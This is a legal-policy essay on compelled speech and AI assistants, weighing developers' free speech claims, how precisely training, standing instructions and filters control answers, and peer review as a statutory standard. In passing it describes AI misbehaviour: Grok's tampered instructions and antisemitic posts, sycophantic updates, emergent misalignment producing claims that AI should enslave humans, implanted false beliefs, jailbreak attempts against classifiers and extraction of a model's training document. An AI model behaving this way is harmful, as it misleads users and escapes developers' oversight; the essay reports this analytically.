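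Robert Post, a prominent critic of *Citizens United*, argues that having a say in a democracy's decisions cannot make ordinary companies feel that those decisions are legitimate. He would protect their speech only for the information it gives people. Schauer (2014), in *Constitutions of Hope and Fear*, replies that people don't exist to express political opinions either, but speak up when it suits them. A company's shareholders and employees can care how a policy affects the company, just as union members can care how it affects their union. Schauer also thinks companies help form public opinion on matters such as trade and the minimum wage. Since Post wants representatives to follow public opinion, Schauer thinks he should not dismiss companies' contribution so quickly.

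These replies are much more persuasive about a company that wants to speak than about one that wants to stay silent. Voters lose an argument if a bank cannot advertise against a tax, but may gain one if a company has to publish something it would rather omit. *Bellotti* therefore gives a developer good reasons to resist censorship without showing why the public should value its silence. *The Disembodied First Amendment* (2023) suggests that courts treat consumer welfare as a proxy for the public interest in cases about companies' commercial speech, as they do in antitrust. Under that approach, a developer that withheld useful facts about its product would often lose.

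Listeners have some interest in a developer's freedom to refuse. Suppose the law makes every assistant recommend the same treatment. A patient who asks three assistants for independent advice will get the same opinion from each, and may trust it more because they all agree. Clearly labeling the recommendation as official would solve most of this problem, so the argument is strongest against official opinions presented as the assistant's own.

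### Distrust of government

The last reason for protecting a company's silence is that a right to refuse makes it harder for officials to control what people read. Someone who fears government can value the right for this reason even if the company has no conscience and doesn't deserve protection. This view fits what Schauer describes as a "constitution of fear", whose main purpose is to prevent abuses of power. He contrasts it with Post's more hopeful view of democracy and does not say which is better.

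Lee would also reject government efforts to improve public information by compelling corporate speech, because they promote official orthodoxy, not because they offend anyone's conscience. Richard Posner, then a federal judge, extended the argument beyond politics in the same collection as Schauer's essay on opportunism. He expected governments to suppress radically unpopular views of any kind, and thought Spain, Portugal and Italy probably did more long-term harm in the early modern period by suppressing science than by suppressing political freedom. His example suggests that official control of answers about health could do serious harm even if health isn't politics.

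Distrust of government, unlike conscience, is a reason to protect both imaginary developers. It is perhaps a stronger reason to protect the listed company, since an official who controlled its answers would reach far more people. But governments also approve medicines and run schools, so distrust needs some limit. Schauer's discussion of election law suggests one. He thinks judges should weigh the harm of upholding bad laws against the harm of striking down good ones, and he is particularly wary of legislators who write the rules for their own re-election. Similarly, officials warrant more distrust when they have a large stake in an assistant's answers. A governor has such a stake in what it says about the governor's record, but very little in what it says about the side effects of ibuprofen.

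A company may also do a poor job of protecting the public's freedom. It can give up its right to refuse in return for a government contract, and it may use its own power to keep opinions from the public, a concern Kramer and Bousquet have about social media.

### Three orders

Suppose first that a state orders every assistant to say, in its own voice, that the state's law permitting abortion is just. The Catholic doctors have an overwhelming objection of conscience. The listed company has little objection of that kind, since most of its managers may agree with the statement and the rest may not care. It can still object out of distrust of the government, because the next officials could require the opposite opinion, as Justice Jackson argued in the flag salute case. Shiffrin's theory also condemns the order if its purpose is to get users to accept an opinion without thinking about it. The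 order is wrong in both cases, but in the listed company's case it mainly wrongs the users.

Next, suppose the state requires a rival's text. The doctors' assistant must show a labelled paragraph by a family planning charity whenever someone asks about contraception, and the listed company's assistant must show a competitor's answer. The doctors may feel that they are helping people to sin, whatever the label says. The listed company's objection is probably commercial, and its users might welcome a second opinion. It could still argue, as Pacific Gas and Electric did, that it would feel pressure to respond. But *The Law of Compelled Speech* notes that the law schools ordered to admit military recruiters probably felt such pressure too, and they lost their case. Someone who distrusts government may care most about who chooses the text, because a rule that lets any competitor supply an answer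 gives officials less power than one that lets a minister pick the charity.

Finally, suppose each developer must publish how often its assistant gives wrong answers to a standard set of questions about drug doses. Nobody has to profess a belief, and patients get useful information. The company may dislike the cost and the embarrassment, but those are objections to regulation in general, and it would be opportunistic to present them as a free speech claim. Distrust of officials still matters a little, because they choose what to measure. If they tested only answers about gender medicine, they would be steering public suspicion towards a subject they cared about. The scoring can raise the same problem. If the test covered contraceptives and counted every refusal to answer as an error, the doctors' score would partly measure their religion, and they would have good reason to object to publishing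 it as a plain fact.

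## How much of a model's answer is its developer's choice

Whether a developer resembles an editor depends partly on how precisely it can control a model's answers. Barthold thinks developers make expressive choices at every stage, while Salib doubts that training can instil much more than broad values and styles. Each is right about some of the tools developers use, because some give far more exact control than others.

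### From training data to output filters

A developer might want its assistant to tell people that moderate drinking has no health benefits, though older and newer studies tend to disagree on this. Its bluntest tool is the choice of training text. It can leave out some websites and repeat medical journals so that they count for more. But the model learns from all the text together, including decades of articles praising red wine, and nobody can predict what it will then produce about wine.

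Leaving text out of the training data works better for removing a whole subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological weapons from it for several models. The models did much worse on questions about that subject but about as well as before on others.

A developer can control a model's answers more exactly by adding its own text to the training data. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues (2025) trained models on machine-written documents that all treated a false statement as true. The models often applied the statement to related questions and repeated it when challenged, although the method worked poorly for statements that contradicted basic knowledge of the world. Salib's doubt about exact control therefore seems too strong. A determined developer could probably train one sentence about wine into a model, but doing the same for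 every subject people ask about would be laborious.

Training on rated answers works well for changing a model's style and general attitudes. If raters consistently prefer answers that are sceptical about wine, the model will produce more of them, but it will also pick up anything else the preferred answers have in common. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that unintentionally made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which had helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check.

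Developers also write down principles and train the model to follow them. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden) says that Anthropic uses its document, which it calls a constitution, to generate practice conversations, example answers and rankings of possible answers. The model can learn the text itself in detail. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its standing instructions. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training.

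Standing instructions are more specific and take effect immediately. The developer could write, "If a user asks about moderate drinking, explain that it has no proven health benefit." OpenAI used this method in January 2026 to make one of its models more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes*. If the model has a search tool, the developer can also choose which documents the model receives, but has less control over what the model takes from them.

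Output filters are the most precise tool for stopping an answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) tested filters Anthropic built to block help with dangerous weapons. Across 10,000 machine-written attempts to get around Claude's safeguards, the filters cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by about 0.4 percentage points. But a filter can only block an answer, for example one that recommends wine, and cannot write a better one.

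### What developers have written down

The best evidence that developers deliberately choose how their models handle contested topics is in the documents they publish. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its rules for how its models should behave, distinguishes between kinds of moral question. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should describe the laws and the main perspectives without taking a side, but if the question is whether slavery should be legal, it should state clearly that slavery is wrong. OpenAI's sample answer on higher taxes for the wealthy gives arguments for and against. The *Model Spec* also tells the model not to avoid a subject just because it is controversial, and gives the Tiananmen Square massacre as an example.

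Somebody had to decide that euthanasia belongs on one side of that line and slavery on the other. Dozens of OpenAI staff have written parts of the Model Spec, and people from many departments approve changes to it, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). This is much like a newspaper's staff agreeing on its house rules.

Yet the same document contains passages that would help a state's lawyers. OpenAI says it aims to represent significant viewpoints "without imposing an editorial stance". It also says that a model pressed to pick a side should remind the user that its answer doesn't necessarily reflect the developer's view. A company could reply, with good reason, that neutrality is itself an editorial policy, as it is for a news agency. But it would have more difficulty explaining why the public should treat an answer as the company's speech when the company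 has trained the model to disclaim it.

OpenAI also leaves many choices to others. By default, an OpenAI model would present both sides of the debate over affirmative action, but a business that builds a product on the model can tell it to argue against affirmative action, and the model should then do so. Users can ask for an argument for almost any position. Neither businesses nor users can override a small set of OpenAI's rules, which are mostly prohibitions on serious harm. An answer about affirmative action may therefore reflect a choice made by OpenAI, a business customer or the user, and readers may not be able to tell which from the wording alone.

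The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI reorganised the document around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

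Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* relies more on explanation than on rules. On politics, the January 2026 version compares Claude's role to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant. Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on heated ones, but it should not pretend a question is open when the evidence is clear. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-purpose models, and some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

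The Decoder reports that Anthropic moved away from a list of separate principles because it wanted Claude to apply broad values in new situations. Anthropic now keeps rigid rules only for a few absolute prohibitions. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI gives a similar reason for its October revision, saying it wants models to exercise good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. This may well be better engineering, but it complicates the legal claim because a developer that relies on the model's judgment has made fewer of the particular decisions itself. That brings the developer closer to Justice Barrett's example of owners who hand control to an AI tool.

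### Grok in May and July 2025

On May 14, 2025, xAI's Grok began replying to unrelated questions on X, including some about baseball, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Some replies treated the claim as disputed, and others mentioned an instruction from Grok's creators to accept it. The next day, xAI said that someone had changed the Grok account's standing instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change violated its policies, promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing the instructions.

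The episode is close to an accidental test of a compelled answer. One person with access could put a political message in front of a huge audience within hours, without retraining the model. But the message appeared where nobody had asked for it, and the model did not reliably endorse it.

On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Two days earlier, xAI had added a published instruction telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. The company removed that instruction after the posts, but its July 12 apology blamed a separate update to the software around the model, which it said had been active for 16 hours. The update had brought back old instructions telling Grok, among other things, not to fear offending people who were politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.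 When users posted extremist remarks, Grok's replies matched them.

xAI did choose those instructions at some point, and an instruction to be blunt is arguably an expressive choice. Praise for Hitler was not a choice anyone at the company admitted to, and it is hard to see it as the company's message.

A smaller problem emerged later the same month with the new Grok 4. When users asked for its opinion on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians, it sometimes searched for what Elon Musk, xAI's owner, had written. xAI explained that the model had responded to questions about its own opinion by looking for the company's or Musk's, and said it had changed the model's instructions. The answers may have matched Musk's opinions quite closely, but apparently xAI had not intended them to.

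### Principles and practice

Grok's failures were unusually public, so they are a poor guide to how often models depart from their developers' plans. *SpecEval* (2025) tried to measure this more systematically by testing 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' published principles. It generated questions aimed at each statement, used the developers' own models to judge the answers, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent. Some of those gaps may be mistakes by the judging models, but developers have little basis for claiming that their own models were biased against them.

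More recent results look better. Özden cites independent researchers who found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 violated its constitution in only 2 percent of tests, which used long conversations designed to trick it. The two figures are not comparable because the researchers used different questions and standards, but they suggest that written principles do influence what models produce and that this influence may be growing.

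OpenAI gives four reasons why its models do not fully follow the Spec. Training may lag behind a revision, may mistakenly teach something inconsistent with the Spec, and can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently elsewhere. The last reason matters most for a court, because the developer may believe it has trained the model to follow a policy when the model has learned something that only looked like the policy.

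Models can also acquire preferences that no document mentions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) made models choose between many pairs of outcomes and inferred their preferences from the choices. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Probably nobody at OpenAI wanted that. But the study forced the model to choose, so the result doesn't establish that it would express such a preference in an ordinary conversation. Other researchers have measured political slants in models' answers, and it is unclear whether anyone intended those either.

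### Three ways to obey an order

Suppose a state orders the developer to give a particular finding about moderate drinking whenever a user asks about it. The easiest way to comply is a standing instruction, which an engineer can write in minutes and which should work for most direct questions. It is less reliable in a long conversation or when a user asks indirectly, for example by mentioning a nightly glass of wine while describing a sleep problem. If the developer words the instruction broadly to catch such cases, the finding may also appear when someone wants a wine for a dinner party, a mild version of what happened to Grok in May. A separate program that adds the instruction only to relevant conversations would reduce the problem.

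One instruction is a small burden, but fifty states could each require dozens, and some would conflict. The method also fails when the developer has published the model's weights, since anyone running a copy can delete the instruction.

A standing instruction may conflict with a developer's public promises. OpenAI has pledged never to use such instructions to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. Its limits on local versions include an exception for legal compliance, and it promises to be open about significant changes that local laws require. A user in the state might therefore learn that a law influenced the answer, which would make the answer less misleading but might also make the user trust it less.

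Alternatively, the developer could give the model a document containing the finding whenever the question comes up. This takes somewhat more work, because the developer has to maintain the documents and match them to questions, but it has few effects on other conversations. The weak point is how the model uses the document. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave six models documents containing deliberate errors, on subjects that included drug doses. The models adopted the error more than 60 percent of the time when they would otherwise have answered correctly, though less often when the error was wildly implausible. Current models may behave differently, but the result suggests that a required document usually overrides what a model learned in training, though not always, and that a mistake in the official document would often reach the patient.

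A model can also distort a correct document when summarising it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared thousands of machine summaries with the original papers and found that models often turned cautious results into broad claims, and did so more often when the prompt asked for accuracy. If the state wants exact wording, the developer would do better to have ordinary software, instead of the model, recognise the question and display the text. The only errors would then come from failing to recognise questions.

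Retraining is the most expensive method and has the least predictable effects. It would suit an order that required the model to treat the finding as true in everything it wrote, including meal plans and essays. But the developer would have to test the whole model again, because training to change one behavior also affects others. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after release. The company had meant only to improve the length of answers, but its monitoring tools detected an increase in flagged content.

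In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and received code with a hidden security flaw. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20 percent of the trained model's answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got rates of up to 40 percent with other narrow datasets, including one of bad medical advice.

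These researchers trained on material that was harmful in itself, so their figures can't be used to predict what would happen if a state required a model to give a respectable finding about alcohol. Betley and colleagues also ran a version in which the user asked for the flawed code for a computer security class, and the effect almost disappeared. The apparent reason for an answer seems to matter as well as its content. A developer might therefore limit the damage by training the model to present the finding as a legal requirement rather than as its own conclusion.

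Anthropic worries about the same mechanism even with much gentler rules. It fears that training Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that doesn't help the user, might make Claude care more about covering itself than about helping people. A rigid order to recite official health advice could plausibly have a similar effect. No published experiment has tested such an order on a leading commercial assistant, so a developer that predicted serious damage would be relying on analogy.

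### What partial control means in court

The burden a developer can claim depends on which of the three methods it must use to comply. If an order requires only a labelled finding, the developer can't persuasively argue that it must rebuild its model, because ordinary software can display the finding in a box. If the order forbids the model from ever implying the opposite, the developer may have to retrain it.

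Özden, a law student when he wrote, would make this distinction part of the constitutional test. He imagines one law against training a robot to kill and another that forbids robots to kill. A company could obey the second with a filter or a mechanical safeguard, without changing its model's values. If retraining those values were the only way to comply with an otherwise neutral law, he thinks intermediate scrutiny would probably apply. In his view, writing a constitution for a model and training the model on it are both expressive, whether or not the model's answers are anyone's speech.

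His argument usefully moves attention from the answer to the people who shaped the model. But a law that changed how Claude behaves would not silence the people who wrote Anthropic's constitution, because Anthropic could still publish every word of it. The test could also, oddly, give more protection to a developer that built a policy deep into its model than to a competitor that enforced the same policy with a filter.

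It seems better to start with the decision that the law would override. A rule that makes an assistant refuse certain requests is usually deliberate, and developers can enforce it quite precisely. But a deliberate rule does not always carry a message. Brown points to the Supreme Court's test in *Spence v. Washington* (1974), under which conduct is expressive if someone intended to convey a message that an audience would recognise. Users may see no message in a guardrail that stops a conversation from becoming too sexual. A refusal to write racist propaganda is more obviously a statement of values, and resembles the removals that the majority in *Moody* thought were protected. A refusal that only saves computing costs has little to do with speech.

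A considered policy on politics gives a developer its strongest case that a model's answers are its own choice. OpenAI can present its written rule on contested moral questions, the sample answers, and tests of whether its models comply. Occasional violations shouldn't defeat the claim, since newspapers also print articles that break their own rules. But the developer should have to show that its policy covers the answer the state wants to change, and a rule about fairness in politics would not establish that the company had decided anything about wine.

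A developer has little editorial choice to defend when its model produces a sentence the developer didn't plan, such as an invented drug dose. The developer could still object to the wording the state wants in its place, and a court could accept that objection without treating the original sentence as the company's speech.

Developers have an incentive to describe their control differently in different disputes. xAI blamed Grok's praise of Hitler on software around the model. Nine months later, in its suit against Colorado, it described Grok's whole development as editorial judgment. Both accounts could be true, because a company can make many deliberate choices and still fail to foresee their combined effect. But a judge would have good reason to ask xAI which of Grok's answers it had chosen.

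## Whether peer review can serve as a legal standard for content

A legislature that doesn't want to leave health answers to developers or write them itself needs an outside authority. The example statute relies on peer review, which is probably the best authority available. But journals use peer review to decide what to print, which is easier than deciding what every assistant must tell the public.

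### What reviewers check

A journal editor usually sends a submitted paper to two or three specialists, who consider whether the methods could answer the question, whether the conclusions follow from the results and whether the authors have overlooked earlier work. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes. Reviewers are mostly unpaid, often don't see the raw data and almost never repeat the experiment, so they have little chance of catching a competent fraud.

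A peer-reviewed paper has survived criticism from a few people who know the subject, but they have not confirmed that it is right. In 2015 a group of researchers called the Open Science Collaboration published the results of repeating 100 studies from three psychology journals. Ninety-seven percent of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36 percent of the repeats found one.

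Supporters of the example statute can accept all this and still argue that the law needs a standard the developer didn't write and can't quietly change. Thousands of journals in many countries use peer review, so no single company or government controls it. A developer can also check fairly easily whether a paper appeared in a reviewed journal, whereas a duty to be "accurate" would leave it to guess what a regulator believes is accurate. Without such a standard, an assistant might draw on forums and advertising that no specialist has checked.

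### Would other reviewers have agreed?

A legal standard should give roughly the same result whoever applies it. Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, tested whether peer review does. They took 12 articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments, each published in a different leading journal 18 to 32 months earlier, and resubmitted each to the journal that had published it, under invented names and universities. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmission. Nine articles went through full review, and the journals rejected eight of them, often citing "serious methodological flaws".

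The rejections look like prejudice against unknown authors, but chance explains them nearly as well. The journals rejected about 80 percent of submissions, so a lottery would have rejected about seven of the nine papers. A legal standard shouldn't depend on either prejudice or chance.

Two later trials measured the luck more directly. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the programme for the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, had two separate committees review the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about 43 of them. Since the conference accepted fewer than a quarter of submissions, one committee rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. The conference's organisers repeated the trial in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed about 23 percent of them, and one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

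Cortes and Lawrence later checked how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers. Reviewers' scores did not predict citations among the accepted papers, but did among the rejected ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. That is mildly encouraging for the example statute, which mainly needs to keep out poor papers. However, authors can keep submitting a rejected paper to other journals, and the statute would require approval from only one set of reviewers.

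There is also good evidence that reviewers favor famous authors. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested this with a finance paper by two members of their team, the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and his former student Sabiou Inoua. Smith had more than 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42, according to *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper’s author is famous*. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23 percent recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent of those who saw no name and 65 percent of those who saw only Inoua's. The experiment used a single paper, so the size of the effect may not be typical. Journals can reduce the problem by hiding authors' names from reviewers, but many leading medical journals don't.

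### Do reviewers favour their own side?

Reviewers may favour conclusions they already hold, which is the more worrying possibility for a law about contested answers. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) asked 75 reviewers for a behaviourist psychology journal to assess a paper on whether rewarding children for an activity later reduces their interest in it. Most behaviourists denied that it does. All the reviewers read the same account of the methods, but some saw results that supported the behaviourists and others saw the same graph with the labels swapped.

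On a scale from 0 to 6, the average recommendation was 3.2 for the welcome results and 1.8 for the unwelcome ones. Reviewers also rated the same methods higher when they liked the results. Mahoney had accidentally left an inconsistency in the number of children, which only 25 percent of the reviewers who read welcome results pointed out, compared with 71 percent of those who read unwelcome ones. The groups had only about 15 people each, but this last difference is hard to explain unless people read more carefully when they hope to find a mistake. Armstrong (1982) drew a similar lesson from his review of research on journals, *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*. His sardonic advice to authors who wanted to get published included not challenging existing beliefs.

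Behaviourism is a scientific school rather than a political one, and the direct evidence on politics is thinner and mixed. In 2012, Yoel Inbar and Joris Lammers surveyed social psychologists, few of whom are conservative. Nearly one in five admitted that they would be at least somewhat inclined to mark down a paper with a conservative perspective, though a survey can't establish how people treat real manuscripts.

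Bias could also operate before any reviewer sees a paper. In *Prosocial Motives Underlie Scientific Censorship by Scientists* (2023), Cory Clark and colleagues argue that scientists often suppress research for well-meant reasons, such as protecting vulnerable groups. They cite a survey of American academics in which 34 percent said peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research, and 25 percent said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. If so, the literature could be slanted even if reviewers were perfectly fair, because some papers never reach them. But the survey doesn't show which findings are missing or how many, and people may keep quiet for reasons largely unrelated to politics. Clark and colleagues present their paper partly as a list of what researchers still need to measure.

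The best evidence against a large political bias comes from Diego Reinero and colleagues (2020), who rated the political slant of 194 psychology articles whose findings other researchers had tried to replicate. If reviewers had been accepting weak studies because of their left-wing conclusions, those studies should have failed to replicate more often, but they replicated about as well as the rest. Most of the articles had little political slant, though, and the method can't detect good papers that journals rejected.

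This suggests that political bias probably matters little for most health questions but could matter a good deal for a few. A reviewer's politics are unlikely to affect their opinion of a paper on ibuprofen, but might affect their opinion of one on gender medicine, abortion or gun injuries. Unfortunately, those are also the subjects on which legislators are most likely to want to change what an assistant tells people.

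### When officials judge the journals

Even if reviewers were fair, officials could decide whose reviews count. In April 2025 Edward Martin, then the interim US attorney in Washington, sent letters to several medical journals, including *CHEST* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He wrote that more and more journals were admitting to being partisans in scientific debates. He asked the recipients how they handled misinformation, whether they accepted articles with competing viewpoints and how funders influenced what they published.

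Some of these are fair questions. Medical journals earn money from drug companies' advertising, and readers have good reason to want to know about it. But Martin was a federal prosecutor, and he asked for a reply by a deadline. The *New England Journal*'s editor, Eric Rubin, defended its editorial independence, and free speech groups objected that prosecutors have no role in a journal's choice of articles. A letter asking a journal to justify its selection of viewpoints is much like the Missouri attorney general's letters to chatbot companies.

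On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which directs federal agencies to rely on science that is, among other things, reproducible, open about uncertainty and "subject to unbiased peer review". The order cites a fall in public confidence in science, false data in published research, and a teachers' union's influence on the government's guidance about reopening schools during the pandemic. Scientists who want to reform research have asked for much of what it requires for years, but thousands of scientists signed an open letter against it. They objected mainly to its enforcement, because agency heads must choose a senior appointee to handle alleged violations, and a political appointee could use the demand for perfect evidence to discard inconvenient findings.

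A few days later Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, called the *New England Journal*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet* corrupt. He said he would probably stop government scientists from publishing in them and have the government create its own journals. A journal run by a health department can use peer review like any other. If the example statute accepted every peer-reviewed journal, officials could start one and publish the findings they wanted assistants to reproduce. If it accepted only journals on an approved list, they could edit the list. Officials could do either without interfering with an independent journal, which could sue over interference and would probably win.

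### Scientific authority in court

American judges have long had to decide how much weight to give peer review. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the families of two children with serious birth defects blamed a drug for morning sickness. Their experts concluded that the drug could cause such defects, based on a reanalysis of published data that was itself neither published nor peer reviewed. The lower courts excluded their testimony because other scientists did not generally accept the method. The Supreme Court told judges to instead consider factors such as whether anyone had tested the theory, its error rate and whether it had passed peer review. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that publication was relevant but not decisive, since some sound ideas are too new or too narrow to have been published.

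This is a sensible use of peer review, but quite different from the one in the example statute. In a trial, a judge considers peer review along with other evidence about one disputed claim, and the other side can call its own experts. Under the statute, peer review would settle the matter in advance for every user.

California tried something closer to that in AB 2098, which took effect on January 1, 2023. The law let medical boards discipline doctors who gave patients false information about Covid-19, defined partly as information that contradicted "contemporary scientific consensus". Six doctors and two organisations challenged it in two related cases. In *Høeg v. Newsom* (E.D. Cal. 2023), some of the doctors said they had advised particular patients against masks or discussed risks of the vaccines. An expert for the challengers listed occasions when the federal Centers for Disease Control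 and Prevention had changed its guidance.

Judge William Shubb blocked enforcement of AB 2098 against the challengers because he found it too vague. *Federal Judge Enjoins Physician Gag Law* reproduces the questions he thought the law left open: who determines whether a consensus exists, among whom it must exist, how much agreement is enough and how recent it must be. Four weeks earlier, a different federal judge had thought the law was probably constitutional. California then repealed the law, and Justia's *McDonald v. Lawson* (2024) reports that the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal from the earlier ruling as moot.

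Shubb also let one of the doctors, Azadeh Khatibi, sue as a patient, because the law threatened her right to receive information from her own doctors. By the same reasoning, a user could probably challenge the example statute even if no developer wanted to. However, it is much less clear that a law that adds findings interferes with the right to receive information.

Peer review is a clearer standard than consensus in one way, since a paper either went through it or didn't. But the example statute requires only "relevant" findings, and most of Shubb's questions would arise again if two papers disagreed.

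The glyphosate case shows what can happen when a state relies on an outside body's scientific judgement. California requires businesses to warn customers about chemicals it lists as causes of cancer. Inside Class Actions' *Citing First Amendment Issues, Ninth Circuit Kills Prop 65 Glyphosate Warning Requirement* (2023) recounts that the state added the weedkiller glyphosate to the list in 2017 because the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, had classified it as probably carcinogenic. The agency bases its classifications on a specialist panel's assessment of published research. The US Environmental Protection Agency and several other regulators disagreed with the glyphosate classification.

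The Ninth Circuit ruled for the farmers and businesses by two votes to one. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that Businesses Have First Amendment Rights* (2023) quotes the majority's objection to warnings about a hazard not known to "more than a small subset of the scientific community". California had relied on a respected body outside the state's control, but the majority gave more weight to the disagreement among scientists than to the body's reputation. It also thought that California could spread its message in ways that burdened the businesses less.

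The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles*, the talk therapy case, made it much less certain that a state is on safer legal ground when nearly all the specialists agree. Colorado had a broad medical consensus behind its ban, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, thought that was enough for a state to regulate treatment by licensed professionals. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that what most practitioners believe today "cannot mark the outer boundary" of what they may say tomorrow. He gave the example of 1952, when the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. A law of that period could have forbidden counsellors to affirm gay clients, and it would have been constitutional under Colorado's argument.

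Gorsuch's example is a strong argument against making consensus compulsory, but critics worry about its consequences. Bloomberg Law's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* expects many challenges to other limits on what professionals may tell patients and clients. The majority left malpractice suits alone because they require a patient to prove that bad advice caused an injury. It also distinguished laws that make doctors explain the risks of a procedure, because those laws regulate speech only as part of a physical treatment. An AI assistant performs no procedures, so that exception doesn't easily apply to the example statute.

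The Court takes a different approach when a state regulates the treatment itself. Nine months before *Chiles*, in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), it let Tennessee ban puberty blockers and hormones for minors with gender dysphoria, although leading American medical associations supported their use. Medical consensus did not settle either case, since it also did not entitle the state in *Chiles* to ban a form of talk therapy.

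### A real law with the same standard

Colorado's law on social media warnings for teenagers is closer to the example statute than any other law an American legislature has passed, because it required platforms to base the warnings on peer-reviewed articles or the state's own bank of sources. Platforms could comply by showing a pop-up after an hour's use or late at night and repeating it at least every half hour. Each violation could cost a platform up to $20,000. A federal judge blocked the law in 2025.

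The Colorado Attorney General (2025) argued that companies had broad discretion over what to write in the required warnings. In *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2025), Judge William Martínez of the federal district court in Colorado replied that this did not matter, because the problem was making companies speak at all. He thought the warnings were not commercial speech, since they sold nothing and would tend to drive users away. He therefore applied strict scrutiny instead of the lenient Zauderer test.

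Martínez accepted that Colorado had a compelling interest in informing young people. But the state could have offered companies incentives to give the warnings voluntarily, or delivered them itself, which its own bank of sources showed it knew how to do. Colorado replied that a lesson at school is no substitute for a warning at the moment of use. That seems psychologically right, but Martínez noted that the state had produced no evidence for it. He also doubted that the difference would be large enough to justify compulsion, so he never had to consider whether the peer-reviewed articles were correct.

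Colorado has appealed. *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (California Attorney General, 2026) announces a brief from 18 attorneys general of both parties, who describe the notices as factual information about a product. The Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups told the appeals court that the message is neither factual nor uncontroversial, according to MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026). In late August, Colorado was still asking the court to let it enforce the law. New York has gone further by writing the warnings itself, and NetChoice sued over that law on November 13, according to Foster's *NetChoice Sues New York* (2026).

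### Working through the example statute

Suppose a 52-year-old woman asks an assistant whether hormone therapy will protect her heart. The example statute requires the answer to reproduce the relevant findings of peer-reviewed research, so the developer has to work out what those findings are.

A state that requires AI developers to reproduce peer-reviewed content must first decide which papers count. Some journals claim to review papers but print almost anything for a fee, so the state would need a definition or a list. It could use the list of journals in MEDLINE, a widely used medical index, but a federal agency runs MEDLINE, and the officials who oversee that agency change with each president. A strict definition would also exclude useful findings that journals had not yet published. In June 2020, researchers in Britain announced that a steroid, dexamethasone, reduced deaths among seriously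 ill Covid-19 patients. British hospitals began using it at once, about a month before the results appeared in a journal. During that month, a developer could have mentioned the announcement but would have had no duty to do so.

The peer-reviewed papers on hormones also conflict. In the 1980s and 1990s, several large studies that followed women over time found less heart disease among those who took hormones. In 2002 a trial with more than 16,000 women found slightly more heart disease among those who took a common combination. Later analyses suggest that the risk depends on a woman's age when she starts.

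An assistant that reproduced everything would give the woman contradictory results. Always reproducing the newest paper would favour novelty, and counting papers would favour whoever publishes most. The best rule is probably to prefer systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question and give more weight to the better ones. But somebody must still put a review's conclusion into words. In 2023 Cochrane, an organisation known for such reviews, published one on masks and respiratory viruses. Many commentators cited it as proof that masks don't work, an interpretation that Cochrane's editor-in-chief called inaccurate and misleading. Under the statute, a developer might have broken the law by either adopting or rejecting that interpretation.

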